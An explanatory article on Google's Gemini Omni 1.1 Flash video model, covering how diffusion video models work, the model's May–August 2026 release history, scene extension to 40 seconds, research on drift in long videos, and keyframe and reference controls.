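# Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash: Google's August 2026 video generation model

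## What Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash is and how video models work

Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash (Omni 1.1 for short) is an AI model that generates and edits short videos with sound. Google released it on 27 August 2026, mainly for developers who want to build video generation into their own software. It updates Gemini Omni Flash, the first model in the Gemini Omni family, which Google released to the public in May 2026 and to developers in June. Google's announcement, *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control*, describes five additions. Developers can extend an existing video in steps of up to ten seconds, up to a total of 40 seconds. They can set the first and last frames of a shot, and supply clips of up to three seconds as references for a character or a movement. They can also make quick, cheap drafts at low resolution and finished versions at up to 4K.

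Google offers the model, in whole or in part, through five products:

- Google AI Studio is a website where developers try out Google's models by hand.
- The Gemini API is the interface through which a developer's own program sends requests to the models and gets results back.
- The Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform is the Google Cloud service for companies that build and run AI applications.
- Google Flow is a video-making studio for creative work, open to paying subscribers.
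- The Gemini app is Google's general-purpose chatbot, where subscribers can ask for a video in conversation.

### Frames, resolution and clip length

A video is a series of still images, or frames, shown fast enough for the eye to see movement. Omni 1.1 produces clips of three to ten seconds at 24 frames per second, the traditional rate of cinema film, according to Google's *Gemini Omni Flash*. A ten-second clip therefore has 240 frames.

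Resolution is the number of pixels, or coloured dots, in each frame. At Omni's default setting, 720p, a widescreen frame is 1,280 pixels wide and 720 high, or about 920,000 pixels in total. A 360p frame has a quarter as many and a 4K frame nine times as many. Google marks both 1080p and 4K as upscaled in its developer documentation, meaning the system enlarges a video the model generated at a lower resolution.

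Each pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue, so ten seconds of 720p video takes about 660 million numbers, not counting sound. These numbers have to be consistent with one another. For example, a violin has to keep its shape from frame to frame, and its shadow has to move with it.

### From noise to video

*Wan* (2025), a technical report from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the full design of a video model. It helps explain how such models work in general, but not how Google built Omni.

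Wan starts with a network called a variational autoencoder, which learns to compress a video into a small grid of numbers (the "latent" version) and to rebuild the frames from that grid with little visible loss. The network divides the height and width by eight, merges every four frames after the first into one time step, and stores 16 numbers at each point in the grid instead of three colour values. This reduces an 81-frame 720p clip, about five seconds at Wan's frame rate, from roughly 224 million numbers to 4.8 million.

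A second network, a diffusion transformer, works on the compressed grid. It learns by looking at spoiled videos. In training, Alibaba's engineers take the latent version of a real video, fill a second grid of the same size with random noise, and blend the two in a proportion *t* that varies between 0 and 1:

mixture = *t* × video + (1 − *t*) × noise

At *t* = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at *t* = 1 it is the real video. The network receives the mixture, the value of *t* and a written description of the video. It has to predict the video minus the noise, which gives the direction each number must move to get from the noise to the video. Suppose one number in the grid is 0.2 in the noise and 1.0 in the video. Halfway along, the mixture holds 0.6, and the correct prediction is 0.8. The mixture alone does not determine that answer, since many pairs of noise and video would give 0.6. The network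 can only predict well by learning what videos tend to look like, and Wan's training data contained billions of images and videos.

Generation uses the same process, but without a real video. The program fills a grid with fresh noise, and the network predicts a direction. The program moves all the numbers a small way in that direction, then repeats the prediction and the move until *t* reaches 1. The autoencoder then turns the finished grid into frames. All the frames in the clip take shape at the same time.

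The prompt influences each of these steps. A text encoder converts the words into numbers, and each layer of the transformer uses an operation called cross-attention to update every patch of the video based on those numbers. Because the training videos came with descriptions, the word "violin" shifts the predictions towards patterns found in training videos of violins. A related operation, self-attention, connects each patch with every other patch in the clip, across both space and time. This is a large part of why an object in the fifth second can still look like the same object as in the first.

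Self-attention also takes a lot of computation. Wan's transformer cuts that five-second 720p clip into 75,600 patches, and the computation grows with the square of the number of patches, so a clip twice as long needs four times as much. At a million patches, attention can take up to 95% of the training time, according to *Wan*. Google has not explained Omni's ten-second limit, but the computation needed for longer clips is a likely reason why short clips are normal across the industry. Seedance 2.0, a rival model from TikTok's owner ByteDance, generates between 4 and 15 seconds at a time, according to *Seedance 2.0* (2026).

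Wan's basic model produces no sound. *LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026), from the software company Lightricks, describes a newer model with two streams, one with 14 billion parameters (values learned in training) for the picture and one with 5 billion for the audio. Both streams turn noise into output at the same time. In every layer they exchange information, matched by position in time, so that the sound of an impact can coincide with the frame where it happens. HaCohen and colleagues argue that adding sound afterwards works less well because sound and picture affect each other, since speech determines how the lips move and the room in the picture determines the echo.

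In AI Engineer's 2026 panel discussion *Generative Media Beyond the Demo*, Dumitru Erhan of the AI laboratory Google DeepMind gave much the same reason for the design of Veo 3, an earlier Google video model. He said that a person speaking is one event that produces both the picture and the sound, and that earlier systems that fitted the lips to the audio afterwards did it badly.

Some models generate video the way a chatbot generates text, predicting small compressed pieces of video, called tokens, one after another instead of removing noise.

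### What Google has disclosed about Omni

Google has published little about which of these designs Omni uses. The fullest summary, *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, covers the version that developers received in June. It reports that Google described Omni Flash as a multimodal transformer trained on text, images, audio and video, but withheld its parameter count and details of its training data. Knowing that Omni is a transformer narrows down its design very little, because Wan's noise-removing network and the models behind most chatbots are transformers too. For Omni 1.1, Google announced what the new controls do, but not what changed inside the model to make them possible.

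Google has been least clear about how Omni relates to Gemini, its main family of AI models. *Introducing Gemini Omni*, Google's launch announcement from May, describes Omni as combining Gemini's ability to reason with the ability to create, and attributes its grasp of physics, history and science partly to Gemini's knowledge. Tulsee Doshi, who heads product for the Gemini models, made the same claim in an interview for Cognitive Revolution's *The Model Eats the Scaffolding*, but gave few technical details. Google's statements are consistent with either a single network shared by Omni and Gemini or a Gemini model that interprets the request and passes instructions to a separate video generator.

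Google's documentation shows a raw response to a video request, with a text entry labelled "thought" between the user's prompt and the finished video. Some reasoning in words therefore seems to come before the pictures, though how much it shapes them is unknown. On the AI Engineer panel, held the day after the June release, Erhan said that the field had not yet quite unified understanding and generating images and video. His colleague Shane Gu said that their team was exploring ways to connect Gemini's understanding of video to Omni through software agents, which would make less sense if one network already understood and generated video well. Nicole Brichtova, also of Google DeepMind, said that the name "Omni" was meant to hint at a future in which Gemini becomes "fully multimodal in and out", though the family so far produces only video.

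Google's published figures for Omni 1.1 differ between services. The Gemini API specification lists a context window (the amount of material the model can take into account at once) of 1,048,576 tokens. Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Preview* lists a maximum input of 131,072 tokens for the version on the Agent Platform. The gap may come from the services' own limits rather than a difference between the models.

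### Editing by conversation

Omni can take a clip it has already generated as input and change part of it. Developers request these changes in short follow-ups through the Interactions API, the part of the Gemini API that keeps a record of earlier turns. In a system like Wan's, rewording the prompt and running the model again would normally mean starting from fresh noise, so the person, the place and the light might all come out differently.

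Google's documentation includes an example of editing a video with two requests. The first contains the model's name and the prompt "A woman playing violin outdoors." Google's servers return a video and an identifier for that turn, and keep a record of both. The second request contains the model's name, the identifier (in the field previous_interaction_id) and the instruction "Make the violin invisible." The servers then return a second video, in which the violin should be gone and the rest of the scene unchanged.

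The second request includes no video file and does not mention the woman or the setting. Without the stored record, the developer's program would have to supply the video and those details. According to VentureBeat, programs used to keep a growing list of every turn and send megabytes of history back and forth with each request. The Interactions API still lets developers send the entire conversation each time, which Google's *Interactions API* guide calls working "statelessly".

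The saving is larger for video than for text because video files are large. To edit a clip from outside the conversation, Google's sample code uploads the file, checks every ten seconds whether Google has finished processing it, confirms that processing succeeded, and then sends the instruction with a link to the file. A follow-up to a generated clip needs only one line of text and the identifier.

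At the May launch, Google promised that characters would stay consistent and that each editing instruction would build on the last. Google is more cautious in its documentation, where it warns that overly descriptive editing prompts can cause unintended changes. It recommends short prompts, with the sentence "Keep everything else the same" added where consistency matters. To take a phone out of someone's hand, for example, Google recommends "Make the phone invisible" over asking the model to remove the phone and fill in the background. The same advice probably explains the odd wording of the violin example.

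It is also unclear how well Omni 1.1 handles long chains of edits. *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API* gives a limit of three sequential edits for the June model. Google's list of limitations for Omni 1.1 doesn't include such a cap, but it doesn't guarantee quality after many edits either.

Google stores the record for 55 days for paying developers and one day for those on the free tier, according to API Evangelist (2026), a blog about programming interfaces. Developers can also switch storage off, which Google recommends, along with two other settings, for faster generation, but later requests then cannot refer back to the video. API Evangelist also warns that a product that relies on history held by Google becomes harder to separate from Google's service. On the free tier, someone who wants to change the violin clip two days later needs to have saved a copy, and has to upload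 it like any other video.

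## From the May 2026 launch to the June developer preview

Veo 3.1, Google's earlier video model, already gave developers most of the controls that Omni 1.1 brought in August 2026. But no single model combined those controls with Omni's conversational editing.

### What Veo 3.1 could already do

Google released Veo 3.1 to developers on 15 October 2025. *Introducing Veo 3.1 and new creative capabilities in the Gemini API* (Fortin, Cobo and Vernade, 2025) described three new controls: developers could supply up to three reference images of a character, object or scene, fix the first and last frames of a shot, and extend a clip that Veo had already made. Google's technical documentation, *Generate videos with Veo 3.1 in Gemini API*, lists the limits of each.

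A Veo clip lasts four, six or eight seconds. To extend one, the developer sends it back with a new prompt, and Veo adds seven seconds that continue from the clip's final second (24 frames). This can be repeated up to 20 times, so an eight-second clip can grow to 8 + 20 × 7 = 148 seconds, more than three times the 40 seconds that Omni 1.1 allows.

The method's weakness is that it uses so little of the earlier footage. Google warns that Veo cannot effectively continue a voice that is absent from the last second. If a man stops talking two seconds before the end of a clip and the next prompt has him speak again, his voice may well change. Extension also works only on Veo's own videos, and only for two days, after which Google deletes them from its servers. Each extension restarts the two-day period.

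A developer can set the start and end of a shot by sending two images, and Veo generates the footage between them. The ending image can't be used without a starting image. In one of Google's examples, the first image shows a ghostly woman on a rope swing in the fog and the last shows the swing without her, so Veo has to generate her disappearance.

Subscribers to Google Flow had versions of these tools before October 2025, but without sound. In *Introducing Veo 3.1 and advanced capabilities in Flow*, Gallegos and Iljic (2025) announced audio for two existing Flow features, "Frames to Video" and "Extend".

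Upscaling came a few months later, in an update that Wong (2026) announced on 13 January in *Veo 3.1 Ingredients to Video*. It raised Veo's maximum resolution from 1080p to 4K, according to PetaPixel's *Google Veo 3.1 Updates Promise Even More Realistic AI-Generated Video* (2026). Google, however, states in its documentation that Veo 3.1 can "directly generate" video at 720p, 1080p or 4K. The two accounts are consistent if "directly" means only that a single request returns a 4K file that Google has already upscaled.

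In either case, Google offers 1080p and 4K in Veo only for eight-second clips, and video extension only at 720p.

Google's list of Veo's capabilities in the Gemini API does not include editing a finished clip by instruction. To change only the colour of a coat, a developer had to rewrite the prompt and generate the whole clip again.

### The launch at Google I/O

Google announced Gemini Omni on 19 May 2026 at Google I/O, its annual developer conference. Paying subscribers got Omni Flash the same day in the Gemini app and Google Flow, and users of YouTube Shorts and the YouTube Create app got it free that week. Google promised developers access "in the coming weeks".

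Omni Flash accepted text, images, video and audio in a single prompt, and produced video with sound. Engadget's *Google's Gemini Omni can generate 'anything from any input,' starting with video* contrasted this with Veo 3.1, which worked from prompts and images. At first, Omni Flash accepted only speech samples as audio input, as 9to5Google's *Gemini Omni, the 'create anything' model, starts today with lifelike video* (2026) noted. Google also held back the editing of speech in existing videos. It promised other kinds of output later. The launch post listed images and audio, while Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, listed images and text in *I/O 2026* (2026), his edited keynote.

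One of Google's demonstrations used a prompt for 26 unusual objects, one for each letter of the alphabet, each with a handwritten label and on screen for about nine frames. At 24 frames per second, the objects take up about 234 of the 240 frames in a ten-second clip, leaving a quarter of a second for the closing slip of paper that reads "THE END". Other demonstrations used one video to guide another. In one, Google applied the motion of a swimming whale to a reflective fluid, with an instruction to show neither the whale nor the water. This kind of video reference did not work for developers when they got the model six weeks later.

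According to eWeek's *Google's Gemini Omni Wants to 'Create Anything' From AI Video Prompts* (2026), Google said it chose the ten-second limit to make the tool easier to deploy to a broad public, and that the limit did not come from the model. The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026) also called the limit a deployment decision.

The computing cost of longer clips could still be the underlying reason, since Google gives video away on YouTube and has good cause to keep its costs down. The limit also outlasted its stated purpose, as paying developers got the same ten seconds in June and Google kept the limit for each generation in Omni 1.1.

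Google warned that a vague editing instruction could lead the model to change parts of a video that the user wanted to keep, eWeek reported. This is consistent with Google's later advice to keep editing prompts short, provided the prompt names precisely the one thing to change and leaves out the rest of the scene.

### The claim of "world understanding"

Google presented Omni as an advance in world understanding as well as video generation. *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026) described it as a combination of Gemini's intelligence with the best of Google's "generative media models", the family that includes Veo and the image model Nano Banana. Google said the result was "a new level of world understanding, multimodality and editing". Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, similarly called Omni "a major leap in world understanding & multimodal editing" in a post. Pichai went further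 in his keynote, classing Omni as a world model and saying that with such models "AI is moving from predicting text to simulating reality".

A world model, in this sense, keeps some internal representation of a scene and how it will develop, including where the marble is, how fast it is rolling and what it will hit. A model without one could still produce a convincing marble, because its training data contained many videos of marbles. Ordinary clips from the two kinds of model may look identical. To tell them apart, a tester would need to use scenes that are rare in the training data, or change one cause, such as the slope of the track, and check whether every later event changed to match.

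Google published no such test at the launch. *Gemini Omni Shipped a Distribution Move* (2026), an analysis by the AI video publication RCTV, objected that the launch post contained no benchmarks, no paper on the architecture and no figures for resolution or duration. The Next Web added that Google had not released scores against its own earlier video models or against competitors.

RCTV also questioned which model had made the physics demonstrations. Google had not labelled them by model, and it had hinted at a larger model, Omni Pro, without giving a release date. If Omni Pro had made them, they were weak evidence of what the version released to subscribers could do. RCTV had no evidence that this had happened, and it concluded that Omni Flash was a very good video model marketed as a "world model". It considered the main news to be the model's free distribution through YouTube Shorts, which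 RCTV said had more than two billion monthly users.

RCTV was wrong to claim that the language grew bolder with each step up the company's hierarchy. Its boldest example was Pichai's statement that Omni "reasons about what should happen next", but the same words appear in the launch post, which was written by Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer of Google DeepMind. RCTV's main objection still stands, and is arguably more pressing, since Kavukcuoglu was well placed to supply the missing results.

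9to5Google found the physics of the rolling marble believable and the sound of each bounce convincing, but it was judging a clip that Google had chosen, so this early praise doesn't settle the question either. Google answered part of the criticism by 30 June, when it referred developers to benchmark results on Google DeepMind's website.

### The developer preview of 30 June

Google released Omni Flash to developers six weeks after the launch, through Google AI Studio, the Gemini API and the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform. The release was a preview, which Google may still change, and it cost the same as Veo 3.1 Fast, a quicker version of Veo. *Start building with Nano Banana 2 Lite and Gemini Omni Flash* promoted conversational editing and the combination of text, images and video in one request. Google also published a list of what did not work.

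Clips were still limited to ten seconds, with longer ones "coming soon", and the model could not yet extend a scene. A developer who wanted a 20-second video had to generate two clips separately and join them in other software, with no guarantee that they would match.

Google admitted that consistency was also imperfect within a clip. Characters could change when the scene changed or the camera panned. Both cases are hard because a character who leaves the picture and returns has to match frames from seconds earlier, and the frames just before the return don't show the character. Google wrote that it was working to improve this, a more modest claim than its promise in May.

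The problem with video references was harder for developers to detect. A request can include a video either as footage for the model to edit or as a reference that shows it a subject or movement. Omni Flash could edit footage, but Google wrote that the model did not process video references correctly, even though the API's schema, which defines what a valid request can contain, accepted reference clips of up to three seconds. A developer could therefore send a valid request with a clip of a dancer, receive a video in which the movement was wrong, and blame the prompt.

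Audio references did not work at all in the API, although Google had offered voice references at the consumer launch.

The limit of three edits in a row is less clear. Google mentioned it further down the same post as an advantage of the Interactions API, saying "users can stack up to three sequential edits", but did not include it in the list of limitations. Google also did not explain whether the service would reject a fourth edit or whether quality fell too far after the third. This matters to anyone building an editing tool, because a hard cap would stop the user's work, while a decline in quality would only make it advisable to start again.

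Companies on the Agent Platform received a longer list of missing features. In *Bringing speed and strong cost performance to the market*, Gerstenhaber (2026) wrote that audio references, video references, control of the last frame, scene extension and higher resolutions would arrive "soon". The preview produced 720p video, according to *Google Pairs Nano Banana Update With Video API*.

Gerstenhaber's post also includes a testimonial that conflicts with this list. An executive at the advertising group WPP, which had early access, praised the model for accepting image, audio and video references. WPP may have used a version with more features than the public preview, or the executive may have been describing the model's intended capabilities. Developers reading the post in June were safer relying on the note about missing features.

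### Choosing between Omni and Veo

Google offered both Omni Flash and Veo 3.1 through the Gemini API. *Video generation in the Gemini API* recommends Omni Flash as the default, for its coherence, consistent characters and conversational editing, and Veo 3.1 for scene extension and control of the last frame. The page is undated, but the advice fits the June preview and not Omni 1.1, which has both of those features.

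The two models were difficult to use together. Suppose a developer needed a 29-second advert of a woman in a red coat walking through a city. Veo could produce it with one eight-second clip and three extensions. If the client then asked for a blue coat, the developer would turn to Omni for the edit, but Google Cloud's *Gemini Omni Flash Preview* lists a maximum input video length of ten seconds. The developer would have to cut the advert into at least three pieces and edit each one separately, with no guarantee that the blue would match.

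If the developer started with Omni instead, they could make the first ten seconds and get the coat right through conversation, but they could not then extend the clip with Veo, because Google allows extension only for videos that Veo generated. The closest workaround was to use the last frame of the Omni clip as the first frame of a new Veo clip. That frame shows the woman, the coat and the street, but not how fast she is walking, and it carries no sound.

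### What Omni 1.1 did about each gap

Google closed most of these gaps on 27 August. The table below compares the June preview with Omni 1.1 as described in Google's announcement and its documentation, *Generate and edit videos with Gemini Omni Flash*.

| Gap in the June preview | Omni 1.1 |
| --- | --- |
| Clips of at most ten seconds | No change for a single generation |
| No scene extension | Extension in steps of up to ten seconds, to a total of 40 |
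| Video references accepted but not correctly processed | Up to three reference clips of up to three seconds each; the model ignores their sound |
| No control of the last frame | Developers can set both the first and the last frame |
| 720p output only | 360p drafts, and upscaling to 1080p or 4K |
| Imperfect character consistency | Google claims an improvement from video references and from using more of the earlier footage in extensions, but gives no measurements |
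| Up to three edits in a row | Google mentions no such figure in the announcement or the list of limitations |
| No audio references | Still unsupported in the Gemini API |

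## Extending a scene to 40 seconds

Omni 1.1 still generates at most 10 seconds of video at a time. To make a longer video, users have to extend a clip repeatedly, by 3 to 10 seconds each time, up to a total of 40 seconds.

### How one extension works

A developer can extend an uploaded video or one that Omni made earlier in the same conversation, which the request identifies by its previous_interaction_id. The request also needs a prompt, which can be as short as "Continue the scene." The model infers from the prompt whether to extend or edit the video. If it infers wrongly, the developer can set the optional "task" field, but Google advises trying the prompt alone first because the field adds strict constraints.

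The model uses the last ten seconds of the video as context for picture, motion and sound. It generates the continuation and alters some of the final frames of the existing footage so that the two parts join smoothly. Google does not say how many frames change, so a developer who has already fitted subtitles or music to the first clip should check them against the new version. If the first clip came from a camera, the end of the recording becomes partly synthetic.

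The prompt should also make clear whether the shot continues or cuts to a new scene, since Omni tends to divide a video into several shots by default. *Extending a video with Gemini Omni Flash 1.1*, a guide from Runware, which resells access to the model, recommends opening the prompt with "the scene continues without a cut" and ending it with a list of what must stay the same, such as the location and the light. The sound usually continues as before unless the prompt specifies a change.

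Extension works only at the end of a clip. To add a missing moment in the middle, a developer would have to cut the clip there, upload and extend the first part, and attach the rest in other software. The new footage might not match the rest of the clip where they join.

### A worked example

Google's launch post includes a chain of three extensions that starts with a woman in conversation and ends in a library of floating books. Suppose the first clip and each extension last ten seconds, and the developer writes a time into each prompt. Omni counts these times from the start of the new footage, so "after 2 seconds" in the first extension means 12 seconds into the finished video. The prompts below are shortened, with times added for illustration.

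| Step | Prompt | New footage | Where the timed event falls | Footage the model uses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First clip | A woman is talking | 0–10 s | – | None |
| Extension 1 | The camera pans to a man with curly hair, seen from behind. After 2 seconds he says "I see it too" | 10–20 s | 12 s | 0–10 s |
| Extension 2 | The camera slowly pulls out to show dusty catacombs. At 5 seconds the music swells | 20–30 s | 25 s | 10–20 s |
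| Extension 3 | The camera pulls out again to show a vast library. After 4 seconds the books begin to float | 30–40 s | 34 s | 20–30 s |

By the third extension, the first 20 seconds are outside the context, including the whole original clip and the man's only line, so the model continues from the catacombs footage alone. Suppose the developer changes the third prompt to a close-up of the woman. If the camera has pulled back so far that she is only a few pixels high, the model has to invent most of her face. Google does not say whether the model still uses the earlier prompts, but even if it does, the words "a woman" would be too vague to determine her face.

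The developer can fill this gap with a reference. Google accepts images and clips as references in an extension, so the developer could submit a still of the woman from the first clip with the third prompt. Some resellers don't offer this. Runware accepts only the source clip and the prompt, while EvoLink, another reseller, allows up to ten reference images, according to its documentation, *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash Video Extend*.

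### Where the 30-second figure comes from

Runware's guide gives the maximum total as 30 seconds, which conflicts with Google's figure of 40. But the guide also lists a source clip of 1 to 30 seconds and an extension of 3 to 10 seconds, which add up to a maximum of 40.

Other services confirm this arithmetic. Artlist, which offers the model to video makers, says in *Gemini Omni 1.1* (2026) that the source video cannot exceed 30 seconds and that each pass adds up to ten. EvoLink has the same input limit and defines the total length as the input plus the added seconds. The longest video these services can produce by extension is therefore 40 seconds. Runware seems to have mistaken the limit on the input for a limit on the result.

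Under these rules, only an input of exactly 30 seconds can reach 40 seconds. An 8-second clip extended twice by 10 seconds is 28 seconds long, and a third extension brings it to 38, which is too long to extend again.

A second discrepancy, over the length of the source video, is harder to explain. Google limits uploads for extension to ten seconds in the Gemini API, and Google Cloud lists the same maximum video length for the Agent Platform, but EvoLink accepts links to MP4 files of up to 30 seconds. Resellers may have a form of access that Google has not documented publicly. Developers who use Google's own services should plan on ten seconds.

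Omni 1.2, the November successor to Omni 1.1, generates clips of up to 15 seconds, but each extension still adds only 3 to 10 seconds, according to the documentation of Pletor, a service that offers the model.

### Uploads and dialogue

Google's ten-second limit on uploads does not apply to videos from the same conversation, so the conversation's stored record matters more for extending a video than for editing one. On the free tier, that record expires after one day. After that, someone who wants to continue a 20-second video cannot upload their whole saved copy. They would have to trim it to the last ten seconds, extend that clip, and join the result to the beginning. The model would not have used the earlier footage anyway, but the clip now counts as an upload, and Google applies a stricter rule to speech in uploads.

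An extension can add new dialogue to a video from the same conversation. In one of Google's examples, a man tells a story at a harbour, and the first extension has his listener ask, "Did your father go out on the boat too?" Google does not support adding dialogue to an uploaded clip in which someone is already talking. If the developer had uploaded the harbour clip, they could still have extended it without new dialogue, for example by having the man look out to sea in silence.

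Google does not explain the rule. It probably wants to make it harder to use a recording of a real person to make them appear to say something they never said. In some regions, Google does not let users extend uploads at all.

As with Veo 3.1, a voice can drop out of the context. The storyteller speaks again in the second harbour extension, but the model would have no sample of his voice if the first extension lasted the full ten seconds and contained only the listener's question. A developer can reduce this risk by keeping the first extension short or giving the storyteller a few words in it.

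### Why ten seconds of context should help

Veo 3.1 used only the final second of a clip to continue it. Unlike a single frame, a second of footage shows how fast a runner is moving, but it can't show all of a pattern that takes longer. If a child on a swing takes three seconds to go forward and back, for example, the final second may show only the swing rising, so the model has to predict how high it will go. Ten seconds of footage would include three full swings.

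The final second also leaves out a character who walked off three seconds before the end. Ten seconds of context would still include her.

Another of Google's chains depends on this kind of memory. The second extension zooms quickly into a character's eyes, and the third circles the whole character, showing a windblown coat and a row of columns. The last second of the zoom probably shows little except the eyes, but ten seconds of context also include the start of the zoom, when the coat and columns were more likely to be in view.

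Research on other models supports the general idea. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Error-Free Long Video Generation*, trained a small version of Wan to generate long videos in five-second clips. In the first stage of training, each clip followed on from at most nine earlier frames, just over half a second of footage. The researchers then added a memory that stored the network's internal data from up to five earlier clips. Without the memory, the system's score for keeping the subject's appearance consistent fell from 0.946 to 0.781, and its score for keeping the background consistent fell from 0.969 to 0.874.

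This resembles Google's step from one second to ten, but Omni 1.1, as Google describes it, always uses the latest ten seconds, while Chang and colleagues' system chooses the earlier clips whose prompts are most similar to the current prompt. Their system can therefore return to a character's first appearance. When several clips are about equally relevant, it prefers the earliest, which tends to contain the fewest errors.

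The length of the context doesn't decide everything either. ByteDance, which had no obvious reason to favor a competitor, reported in *Seedance 2.0* that its own model was notably worse than Veo 3.1 at extending videos, although Veo had only one second to work from.

### Why errors still build up

A longer memory also preserves mistakes. If the first extension comes out slightly too orange, the model treats the orange light as part of the scene when it generates the second, and adds another small error. It then generates the third from the second alone. Researchers call this gradual decline "drift".

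*Packing Input Frame Context in Next-Frame Prediction Models for Video Generation* (Zhang and Agrawala, 2025) argues that drift and forgetting are hard to fix together. Relying more on earlier footage helps a model remember what a character looked like, but it also passes on more errors and makes them harder to recover from.

FramePack keeps a long history by storing older frames in less detail. The latest frame in the compressed version of the video takes up about 1,560 tokens, the one before it half as many, the one before that a quarter, and so on. Since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2, the whole history takes at most about 3,120 tokens, however long the video is. Storing a hundred frames in full detail would take about 156,000.

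FramePack also changes the order of generation. For a video that starts from a user's image, it generates the last section first and works backwards, so each new section moves towards an image of known quality instead of away from it.

Zhang and Agrawala measured drift by scoring the first and last 15% of the frames in each video and taking the difference. Their long test videos lasted 30 seconds. The results below are in percentage points, and lower is better. The clarity score measures noise and blur, and the anatomy score covers hands, faces and bodies.

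| Method | Drift in clarity | Drift in anatomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated generation from an image | 9.51 | 19.88 |
| FramePack in forward order (ten variants) | 3.12–3.43 | 15.95–20.89 |
| FramePack in reverse order (final version) | 2.25 | 8.58 |

When FramePack generated video in forward order, its longer memory came with much less drift in clarity but little improvement in anatomy. Anatomy improved clearly only when the model worked towards a known image. Omni's extensions run forwards, and Google describes no way to set the final frame of an extension in advance. If Omni behaves like FramePack, ten seconds of context could keep the picture sharp without keeping a character's hands right.

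One cause of drift is that models are commonly trained to continue real footage, which has none of the flaws of generated video. When they continue their own output, they encounter flaws they never learned to correct. *Rolling Forcing* (2025) explains that this is difficult to fix because ordinary training compares the model's prediction with the correct answer, and no real video continues a flawed, generated one.

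Self Forcing, a method published in 2025, avoids this problem. During training, the model generates a video piece by piece, building on its own earlier pieces as it would in use. A second video model, which processes the whole clip at once, then guides the first towards realistic results, so training doesn't require a correct version of each frame.

Self Forcing reduces drift, but *Rolling Forcing* reports that severe errors still build up once a video runs longer than those in training. *Self Gradient Forcing* (2026), which presents a competing method, shows a Self Forcing video in which the view eventually jumps, the scene breaks and the character's identity changes. *Trajectory Forcing* (2026) adds that colours shift and pictures blur even in systems without the mismatch between training and use.

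Part of the reason is statistical. *DCARL* (2026) considers a generator with no systematic bias, whose errors are as likely to make the picture too bright as too dark. In the simplest case, where each step passes on all earlier errors and adds an independent one with variance σ², the variance after *N* steps is

variance = *N* × σ²

The typical error is the square root of this, so it grows with √*N*. After three steps it is about 1.7 times as large as after one. A constant bias grows faster. If every step makes the picture 2% brighter, the picture is about 6% too bright after three steps.

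Chang and colleagues looked at where the errors come from. At each step of turning noise into video, the network's prediction implies an estimate of the finished clip, and the final clip is a weighted average of all these estimates. The early estimates mostly settle broad areas of colour and light, and the late ones add fine detail. The researchers found that both ends of the process introduced errors, which showed up as colour casts, wrong exposure and excessive sharpness, while the middle was fairly stable. They therefore averaged only the middle estimates. Together with the memory of earlier clips, this slowed the decline in image quality considerably:

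| Part of the video | With both changes | With neither |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0–30 s | 0.667 | 0.609 |
| 30–60 s | 0.660 | 0.549 |
| 60–90 s | 0.650 | 0.480 |
| 90–120 s | 0.641 | 0.405 |
| 120–150 s | 0.634 | 0.353 |
| 150–180 s | 0.614 | 0.308 |

Without the changes, quality fell by about a tenth in the second 30 seconds. Commercial models have the same problem. Chang and colleagues show a 30-second video from Kling, a model by the Chinese company Kuaishou, that becomes too sharp and saturated.

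### How much Omni 1.1 drifts

Google claims that the longer context improves visual consistency, but it published no measurement of drift over 40 seconds in its launch post or developer documentation. One could easily apply Zhang and Agrawala's method by generating many 40-second videos and comparing the first six seconds of each with the last six.

The figures for other systems probably overstate the problem for Omni, because it needs fewer joins and so gives errors fewer chances to build up. A 40-second video has three joins in Omni and seven in Chang and colleagues' system, which generates five seconds at a time. Veo 3.1 needs five to pass 40 seconds from an eight-second clip. However, Omni's final extension has no access to the first 20 seconds, so it can't use the original clip to correct a colour or a face.

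*Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains the closest published test of Omni's memory. Omni 1.1 was given a 2.5-second clip of three balls rolling into a tunnel and asked to continue it. The output contained a fourth ball, and the balls were out of their lanes. A longer context window would not have helped, because the clip fit well within ten seconds of context. However, the test used an interface that repaints existing frames, whereas scene extension adds new ones after them. The result is a reason to check for extra or missing objects after an extension, but it is little evidence of how often they occur. ByteDance found missing subjects, duplicated subjects and inconsistent colours when Seedance 2.0 continued a video.

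Runware's guide shows a more successful case, a 24-second drone flight past wind turbines made from an eight-second clip and two extensions. Runware says the light and the flight path stayed consistent because every prompt mentioned them. This is a single example chosen by a company that sells the service, with no comparison to a video whose prompts left those details out. Repeating them takes little effort, though, and Runware warns that doing so matters more with each extension because changes in identity accumulate.

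A cut to a new shot may also help. *StableWorld* (2026) found that a model trained with Self Forcing rarely collapsed when the scene changed often, but deteriorated badly when it stayed in one scene with little movement. With Omni, a developer could ask for a new shot of the same characters at each extension. Viewers would be less likely to notice the light changing because the shot would not be continuous. The characters might change instead, a weakness Google admitted in the June model, so a cut works best with reference images.

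Each edit also passes the video through the model again. In tests of other companies' editing systems, *VideoBanana* (2026) found that picture quality hardly changed after one or two rounds of editing, then fell quickly. By the fifth round, one system's picture quality was 57% below the source. The paper's own system, also called VideoBanana, avoids this by rebuilding from an earlier version of the video.

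A developer can do something similar with Omni by keeping the identifier of every version. If the third extension goes wrong, they can send a new request that starts from the 30-second version instead of editing the flawed result.

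## Fixing the first and last frames, and using video references

Developers can give Omni 1.1 an image as a keyframe, which appears in the finished video as its first or last frame. They can also give it an image or a clip as a reference, which shows the model a subject, style or movement but does not appear in the video.

In one of Google's examples, the developer supplies a drawing of a fish jumping out of water and asks for realistic footage that uses the drawing "only as a guide for movement". The drawing is a reference, so it doesn't appear in the video. If the developer made it a keyframe instead, the video would open on the drawing.

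Omni has to infer from the wording of a request whether the images are keyframes or references, because both kinds of request have the same form. Google's sample request for keyframes contains two images and a sentence about a green forest at sunrise turning into a snowy forest at night. Its sample for references contains two images, of a cat and some yarn, and a sentence about the cat playing with the yarn. If Omni treated the cat and yarn images as keyframes, the video would open on the cat and end on the yarn.

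### A request with two keyframes

A keyframe request works much as it did in Veo 3.1. The developer sends two images and a prompt that describes the transition, and the model generates the footage between them. Google calls this interpolation.

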